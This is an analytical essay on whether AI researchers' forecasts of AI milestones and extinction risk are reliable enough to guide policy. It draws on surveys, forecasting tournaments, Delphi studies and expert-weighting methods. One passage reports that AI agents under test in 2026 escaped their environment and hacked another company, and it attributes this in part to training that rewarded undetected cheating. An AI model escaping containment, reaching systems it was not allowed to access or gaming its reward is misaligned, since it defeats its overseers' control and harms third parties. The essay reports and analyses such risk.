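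Forecasts of AI's economic effects can depend heavily on the forecasters' expertise. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a study in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and its partners put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups gave broadly similar probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, though the superforecasters leaned toward slower progress. The groups differed more about the consequences. Even assuming rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected economic growth of more than 4% a year. Klement suspects them of talking up their own industry. They may also understand better what rapid progress would involve, while economists know more about why new inventions take so long to raise output. An official planning a budget should give the economists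 more weight on growth and the AI specialists more weight on how likely each scenario is.

Experts can misjudge even their own work. AI researchers know better than anyone what their job requires, but they also have the most reason to think it is hard. In 2023, ESPAI respondents expected "AI researcher" to be the last of the four named occupations to become automatable, later than surgeon.

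## How accurate are AI researchers as forecasters, and do other methods do better?

In 2016, AI researchers were roughly right about how many small tasks AI would soon manage, but often wrong about which ones. They have since badly underestimated progress in mathematics, as have skilled forecasters from outside the field. Nobody can check their estimates of extinction risk in the same way, and the methods that improve short-term forecasts have so far done little to settle how high that risk is.

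### The 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) checked the median forecasts for 32 tasks from the first ESPAI round. A task counted as feasible in the survey if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Outsiders can't see what a laboratory could do, so Levermore looked for public demonstrations. In February 2023, he compared these with the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey, which allowed laboratories the additional year to build each system.

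The forecasts implied that about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and Levermore counted ten that were. These six illustrate the range.

| Task, in the survey's words | Even chance by | Levermore's verdict in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2019 | Feasible |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2020 | Not yet |
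| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | Not yet |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2026 | Feasible |
| "Transcribe human speech with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" (at the level of an ordinary person) | 2026 | Feasible |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" (a mathematics contest) | 2051 | Not yet |

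AI could write Python code and transcribe speech years before the researchers expected, but playing Angry Birds and folding laundry took longer than they had forecast. Levermore saw a pattern in these errors, with AI moving faster than forecast in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics.

The researchers' probabilities matched the outcomes fairly well. None of the four tasks they had given less than a 10% chance had become feasible. Six of the twenty tasks with a chance between 10% and 49% had become feasible, as had three of the seven between 50% and 89% and the only task above 90%, winning at poker. Good forecasters would get similar proportions, but with so few tasks a mediocre group could get them by luck.

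Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. Levermore calculated that they would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times closer.

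A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored the same. The researchers didn't know that total in advance, so they deserve credit for nearly getting it right, but they weren't much good at picking out the tasks that would come first. They did have some idea of the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random. He also rounded most of their probabilities down, which probably made their score worse.

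Some of the verdicts are debatable. About three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Levermore judged that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. He allowed for such errors by estimating that between 7 and 15 of the tasks were feasible.

He also used only the answers of people who named years for fixed probabilities, because the other group's first forecasts were for 2026. The two groups sometimes disagreed widely. The first gave AI a 50% chance of producing a top-forty song within ten years, and the second gave it 27.5%. Those ten years have now passed, so researchers could score both question formats on the same tasks. That would help show which of the two very different dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) deserves more trust.

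### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 AI Impacts added a much harder task to its survey. Given a list of famous open questions in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, an AI system would have to "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2050, according to VentureBeat.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified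 the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The problem clearly qualifies, but the requirement "without more input from humans" is harder to satisfy. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A strict judge would therefore not count the proof as a demonstration of the milestone. However, the survey asked about feasibility, so the milestone is met if a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a system that does such work with no guidance. That seems likely, because Claude had overtaken Alpöge by the end. Even if the milestone were not met until 2030, the researchers' date would be twenty years too late.

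A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 allows for earlier dates, so one early success doesn't refute it. If the researchers' probability had risen evenly over the 27 years, they would have given the first three years about a 6% chance, and events that unlikely do happen. But bad luck is a poor explanation when forecasts are repeatedly too late. In 2016, researchers didn't expect AI to match the best Putnam contestants until the middle of the century, but a laboratory whose AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis could very probably achieve that now. In 2025, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and it did so in 2026.

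These misses all concern mathematics, so they are better evidence of one large error than of a general tendency to underestimate AI progress. Another mathematical milestone may still be some way off. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that within 22 years AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for the top journals, and come up with those theorems itself. One proof is not routine, and AI did not come up with the conjecture, which dates from 1859. The researchers expected the theorem-proving milestone five years before the Millennium Prize one, but the order may be reversed.

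### From milestones to extinction

The record on milestones is very little help in judging how far to trust the 5% and 10% estimates for an extinction-level outcome, mainly because nobody can score those estimates.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.5%. If humanity survives, their Brier penalties will be 0.0025 and 0.000025, both close to the perfect score of zero and too close together to show who had the better judgment. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. We can check a weather forecaster's 5% forecasts against hundreds of days, but we can check forecasts of extinction by 2100 against only one outcome.

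We could still trust the estimates if people who forecast well in the short run also did so in the long run. Levermore cites some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but found no evidence on whether it carries over from near to distant events. The questions also differ in subject, since a forecast about LEGO depends on robotics, while a forecast about extinction also depends on how governments and companies behave.

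Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They take the wide disagreement as a sign of inaccuracy, since people who give very different answers can't all be close to the truth. They also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be quite good. Averaging works when the errors are unrelated and cancel out, but it wouldn't help if most researchers shared a mistaken picture of how AI will develop, as they seem to have done with mathematics.

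### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem by asking the same people about the near and the distant future. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and asked them 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four stages of forecasting and discussion that participants went through. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. If the participants with the best short-run records had agreed about the long-run risks, that would have been a good reason to prefer their view.

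The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI specialists' 3%. Grace and colleagues report 95% intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI specialists. These intervals overlap slightly, so a larger sample might show hardly any gap or a much bigger one. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks also gave a higher figure than the superforecasters, 2%, so AI specialists overrating the importance of their own subject can't fully explain the difference.

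Four months of debate barely moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and asked them to find questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. This approach is sensible because both sides learn what to watch for, but they may have to wait until 2030 for the answers.

By mid-2025, 38 of the original questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the two groups on four of them that measured AI progress. Three of the four concern scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

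| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone could cite this table as a reason to discount the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, because people who underestimate AI's capabilities may also underestimate the harm it could do.

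The climate questions weaken that argument. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

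The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their views on the long-run risks, and found that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. The tournament therefore gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% over the other. With only 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship between accuracy and concern, and the questions due in 2030 will allow a better test.

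### Trends and models

Most individual participants did no better than two simple rules the institute tested, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or things that change slowly. Members of the public did far worse than the participants, so knowledge still helped. The group's median forecast was more accurate than a single person's by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

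An official who wants to know how AI will score on a test next year should therefore look at the recent trend as well as expert opinion. But extinction and the automation of all work have no series of past measurements from which to draw a trend.

Some researchers have built models to estimate when human-level or economically transformative AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues summarize a review in which the models' median dates range from 2052 to after 3000, depending on the approach, such as comparing AI with biological brains or counting the scientific insights still missing. Forecasts based on human judgment, including those on the forecasting site Metaculus, fell between 2039 and 2060, though the Metaculus date has since moved to 2031. The models usefully make their assumptions visible, but their dates vary much more than those based on human judgment. Sarma and colleagues note that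 the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate any of these methods.

### Cooke's method

Volcanologists also have to advise governments when experts disagree and data are scarce. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995, they used a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It weights each expert's judgment by their performance on a test, regardless of seniority.

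The organizer starts by asking the experts ten or more seed questions. The experts don't know the answers, but the organizer does or soon will. For each question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below their low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above their high value.

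The calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that fell into the four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The mismatch is

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

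Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten seed questions. One true answer falls below Anna's low value, one falls above her high value, and four fall in each of the two middle intervals. Her mismatch is 0.044, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. Ben is overconfident, so two true answers fall below his low values, two fall above his high values, and three fall in each middle interval. His mismatch is 0.31, which gives a score of 0.10.

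An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ranges. It measures how much the expert's answer differs from an even spread over all plausible values. If these run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero because that matches an even spread, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Say that Anna averages 0.6 over the ten questions and Ben averages 1.2.

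Each expert's weight is the product of their two scores, so Anna gets 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.50 and Ben gets 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are about 80% and 20%. The organizer can also set a minimum calibration score, and experts below it get no weight. If Anna then gives a 10% chance of a dangerous eruption this month and Ben gives 40%, the combined forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, compared with 25% under equal weights.

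AI Impacts already collects forecasts in nearly the right form for scoring their accuracy, since half of its respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. If it added some milestones expected within a year or two, it could give more weight to the HLMI forecasts of respondents who predicted those more accurately. This would make the questionnaire longer and probably reduce the number of replies.

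Cooke's method would help much less with extinction, because the seed questions have to resemble the real one. A volcanologist's answers about past eruptions are relevant to the next eruption, but there are no past AI takeovers to ask about. The tournament also suggests that the weights would hardly matter. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold similar views on extinction, giving the accurate ones more weight barely changes the combined estimate.

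### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 to follow a fixed group of forecasters. The group includes more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They answer new questions every month and explain their reasoning in writing, and the institute plans to continue until 2028. If few people drop out, changes in LEAP's results are much less likely than changes in ESPAI's to come from differences in who replied. The outcomes of many LEAP questions will also be known within a few years, so the institute will gradually learn whose forecasts are accurate.

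In an early analysis, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. So it seems to matter little which of these professions an official consults, at least on questions about AI progress.

Superforecasters no longer appear to expect slower AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

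LEAP's most useful contribution to the debate about risk is a question that links risk to the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports panelists' estimates, from the survey of May and June 2026, of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists gave one estimate assuming that AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

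| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Through this link, the record on milestones has some bearing on risk. A panelist who holds the median views for 2100, considers only these two scenarios, and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the recent surprises in mathematics persuaded her that rapid progress is 60% likely, her estimate would rise to 6.8%. By their own reasoning, experts who find they have underestimated AI progress should raise their risk estimates, although not by a huge amount.

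The 2% and 10% are still guesses. Nobody will be able to check the forecasts for whichever scenario doesn't happen, or check those for 2100 until long after the panel has ended. Even the short-run questions can be hard to settle. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

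### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer a set of questions, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. ESPAI respondents never see one another's arguments, and nobody corrects them if they misread a definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three. They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of respondents per estimate ranges from 34 to 163.

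For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies took no further measures, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

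Asking about each risk separately, with and without precautions, gives officials some idea of where action might help. The estimate for misaligned AI fell from about 17% to 9% with "pragmatic" measures. But the organizers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another strict licensing. The organizers also didn't ask which measures would work.

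More rounds of discussion can't correct for a bias in who takes part. Of the 826 people whom the organizers invited directly or whom other participants recommended, 163 completed the survey. The organizers couldn't track invitations for the other participants, who volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The organizers acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in. If the first-round average is too high for these reasons, experts who revise toward it will agree more without becoming more accurate.

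The Delphi results are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance that AI would cause any event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly as high a probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50.

Part of the explanation must be that the Delphi definition includes political and social harm. Another part may be that LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts rated harm over five years. The organizers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who added up the losses could count a type of fraud that costs $25 billion a year as a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, which the organizers attribute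 to its threshold of 800 million deaths.

In MIT Sloan's press release on the study, the organizers warn against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure, but they can compare each forecast with events in September 2030. Deaths and financial losses should be fairly easy to count, but people may disagree about whether AI caused them, or whether democracy has collapsed.

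## Should a policy position start from the survey estimates?

Anchoring on a survey means starting from its estimate and moving away only on further evidence. An official who anchored on the 2024 ESPAI would start from a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome, whatever her own impression, and would have to explain any other figure. Anchoring is a reasonable way to decide whether governments should take the risk seriously, but it is much less useful for deciding how much to give up to reduce it.

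### The case for anchoring

The argument for starting from the survey estimates has four premises. Every policy on advanced AI assumes something about the future. AI researchers know the technology better than policymakers do. The average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess. And a published figure that no party to the debate chose makes it harder for anyone to pick a convenient one. If all four premises are true, officials should start from the survey estimates unless they have something better.

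Grace argues for the first premise in her FAQ for AI Impacts. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing at the benefits and harms. She would rather it used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is in charge. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He was worried about the United States failing to "win AI". He gave no probability, but his position makes sense only if the risk is small or if slowing down would do little to reduce it.

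The claim about averages is partly a theorem. For any set of guesses,

(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the guesses.

Suppose three researchers answer 2%, 10% and 30%, and the right answer is 8%. Their average is 14%, which is six points too high, so its squared error is 36. The individual squared errors are 36, 4 and 484, which average about 175. The variance is about 139, and 175 − 139 = 36. Because a variance can't be negative, the average guess never has a larger squared error than the guesses have on average. An official who can't tell which of her advisers is best should therefore prefer their average to the word of any one of them. But the average can still be bad. If the right answer were 0.01%, all three researchers would be far too high, and so would their average. (The theorem also applies only to the mean, while most headlines quote the median.)

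Politicians already get convenient numbers by choosing which experts to cite. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton when he called for action in November 2026. An opponent could just as easily cite LeCun, whose estimate is close to zero. ESPAI also leaves some choice, between the median and the mean, but a politician who starts from either would have to give a reason for moving to 0.01% or 90%.

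People who accept this argument differ over how far to take it. In Lewis and Habryka's *Trusting experts*, Gregory Lewis says one should always move one's view toward an idealized expert consensus, after working out which kinds of expert are most relevant. Even this doesn't imply adopting ESPAI's estimates, because machine learning researchers are only one relevant kind of expert. Grace wants the estimates only to prompt closer analysis. A government that followed her advice would respond to the 10% median by commissioning a study rather than using the figure directly in its calculations.

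### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' numbers. They point out that if the two of them put the probability of an alien landing at 80%, people would ask for evidence rather than start preparing. A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and they argue that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

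The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar events in the past, known as a reference class. Car insurers do this with accidents. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, but that is good enough to set a premium. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people. None of these helps much in judging whether anyone can build a machine far more intelligent than people, or whether people could control it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend in those deaths would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

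A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how companies and governments will develop AI and whether they will keep control of it.

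That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support with a record of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such a record is almost no evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. They imagine one perfect forecaster and another who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast events of every probability from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which of them is better.

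Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they conclude that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable. The number is so large because only one forecast in a hundred in their example concerns an event less likely than 1%. Someone who tested the second forecaster only on rare events would quickly detect her exaggeration. Suppose she gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and none happened. If her figures were right, the chance of that would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But their conclusion does hold for AI, because nobody has 500 comparable events to test her on.

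Their other, political argument is that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an unexplained 10% is such a belief. Companies and programmers who would lose from a ban on openly released models could fairly ask where the number came from. This is a serious demand, but the people a catastrophe would kill could similarly ask why their government let companies run the risk on an equally unsupported guess that it was small.

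In October 2026 the two republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They say they have nothing against forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its LEAP panel. They want policymakers to recognize that probabilities of extinction from AI don't come from a validated method, unlike almost all the other forecasts policymakers see.

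That is still true, although there is now more evidence to argue about. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim for full control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a more mundane explanation, that training had rewarded undetected cheating and that OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment with its standard safeguards off. Both accounts could be correct. The incident can reasonably change someone's estimate, but there is no formula for converting it into a probability of extinction.

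### Does refusing a number avoid assuming one?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. In a comment on their essay on the blog AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions would increase it. Englander added that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

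The hidden assumption is easier to see in Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition in AI, including through open releases of models, and accept that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Say that openness brings a benefit B if no such AI appears and a loss L if one does, and let p be the chance that one does. Openness is then worthwhile only if

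(1 − p) × B > p × L, or in other words p < B / (B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, p has to be below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor never state a value for p, but their advice is good only if p is low enough. They also want governments to be ready to change course. That would reduce the loss, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

They do forecast the pace of change. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and is glad that people research them, but he expects AI to have its largest effects over decades, partly because earlier technologies such as electricity took that long. He may well be right, but he is forecasting from past technologies, and the 2024 essay dismissed the industrial revolution as a guide to extinction risk.

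Their better defense is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. A government without a good estimate of the risk should then leave developers alone, and this argument doesn't require anyone to believe that the risk is low. But a government that follows this rule acts exactly as it would if it believed the risk was low, so someone who fears a catastrophe has no reason to regard the rule as neutral.

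Replacing numbers with words wouldn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a blunt warning to a falsely precise figure, but a word like "plausible" can hide just as much disagreement.

### Does disagreement favor inaction?

Hanania recommends an article by the economist Scott Sumner on how outsiders should assess the risk from advanced AI, but objects that outsiders have no consensus among researchers to trust. Even if researchers were as divided as he thinks, their disagreement would not be a reason to act as if the risk were zero.

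Suppose a safety rule costs $5 billion and eliminates a risk of losing $100 billion. If all the experts put that risk at 10%, the expected loss without the rule is $10 billion, and the rule is worth having. Now suppose half the experts say 0.1% and half say 20%. An official who trusts both camps equally gets an average of about 10%, so the rule is still worth having.

The disagreement does raise the value of further research. If a study could show which camp is right, the official would either adopt the rule at a cost of $5 billion or skip it and accept an expected loss of $0.1 billion. Her average cost would fall from $5 billion to $2.55 billion, so the study would be worth up to $2.45 billion. If all the experts instead said 10% and no study would change their minds, the study would be worth nothing. Wide disagreement is therefore a good reason to pay for research, and to take precautions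 in the meantime if waiting is dangerous.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* reaches the same conclusion from the modest premise that there is a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Many people who think extinction very unlikely could accept this, because it requires only that they can't rule extinction out. The weak point is the word "precautionary", which covers everything from a research grant to a worldwide ban, and a 1% chance might easily justify the grant but not the ban.

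Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small the chance that God exists. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad. It has less force against arguments based on the survey figures, because homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than 5%.

### Goldman's five tests

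A policymaker who has to choose between experts without being able to judge the subject is a "novice" in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's terms. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

Novices usually can't check technical claims, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other side has no reply. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that a polished debater can look better informed than he is. ESPAI gives officials little evidence of this kind, because most of its questions ask for numbers without reasons. Christiano spent three lectures explaining why he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Critics can therefore attack particular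 steps in his argument, and officials can see how well he defends them. His one estimate may deserve more weight than many survey answers, provided officials also look for the best-argued case on the other side.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call AI dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. One expert's warning then doubles the odds that AI is dangerous, and warnings from ten experts who judge independently multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If nine of the ten just repeat the first, their warnings add nothing, because they would have repeated a false alarm just as readily. AI researchers don't just repeat one another, but many have heard the same few arguments from the same few people, and few ESPAI respondents have thought about the subject in depth. A thousand of their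 answers are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, so the number of people who agree may sometimes matter more than Goldman allows. For example, someone who chooses carefully whom to believe is more likely to repeat a good argument than a bad one, so their agreement adds a little evidence.

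ESPAI respondents have credentials in machine learning, but not in the other subjects that an estimate of extinction depends on. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a complaint by Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. The complaint applies equally to insiders who rule extinction out.

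Interests can distort even honest opinions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions but only 5% of those with drug company sponsors did. AI researchers also benefit when their field succeeds, which could lead them to play down its dangers. But people who went into AI because they thought it would change the world may overestimate its power to do harm as well as good. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a similar dispute about company leaders who call for a slowdown. Some people find their warnings especially credible because they are building the technology, and others suspect they want an excuse to spend less. Officials can't tell from researchers' interests whether to adjust the survey figures up or down. At least ESPAI respondents get no publicity for their answers, because AI Impacts publishes them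 without names.

Goldman thinks a record of past success may be the best evidence of expertise. In his example, only an astronomer can predict today that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Predictions of AI milestones can be checked in the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting past milestones is some evidence of skill at predicting the next ones. Officials can examine researchers' record on milestones, which is mixed, but researchers have no record of predicting extinction and can't acquire one.

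### Other places to start

The survey's weaknesses matter less if the alternatives share them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who uses a figure at all should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. After they wrote this, the short-term results of the 2022 tournament showed no such advantage. An official who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore gets a much lower number than the survey's, without good evidence that it is more accurate.

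Another option is to study the arguments and form one's own view, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers is doing. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he is not an expert but joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and decided he should think it through. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle such questions themselves, since experts' training gives them a significant advantage. That advantage is probably smaller for extinction than for most subjects. If forecasters have no special knowledge behind their estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a careful outsider loses little by thinking independently. But a minister's private conclusion is a poor basis for government policy, because it may change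 with the next minister and the public can't examine it.

Officials could also use a range instead of a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two is your ignorance. You might give a single probability of 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that would hide how little you know.

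Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). If the expert has to give a single probability, Lohn calculates it as C / (C + N). A probability of 25% could come from C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, which describes someone who thinks they have all the information they need. It could also come from C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which describes someone who knows almost nothing. ESPAI would record 25% for both. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to follow up any expert's probability by asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. AI Impacts could easily add these two questions to its questionnaire.

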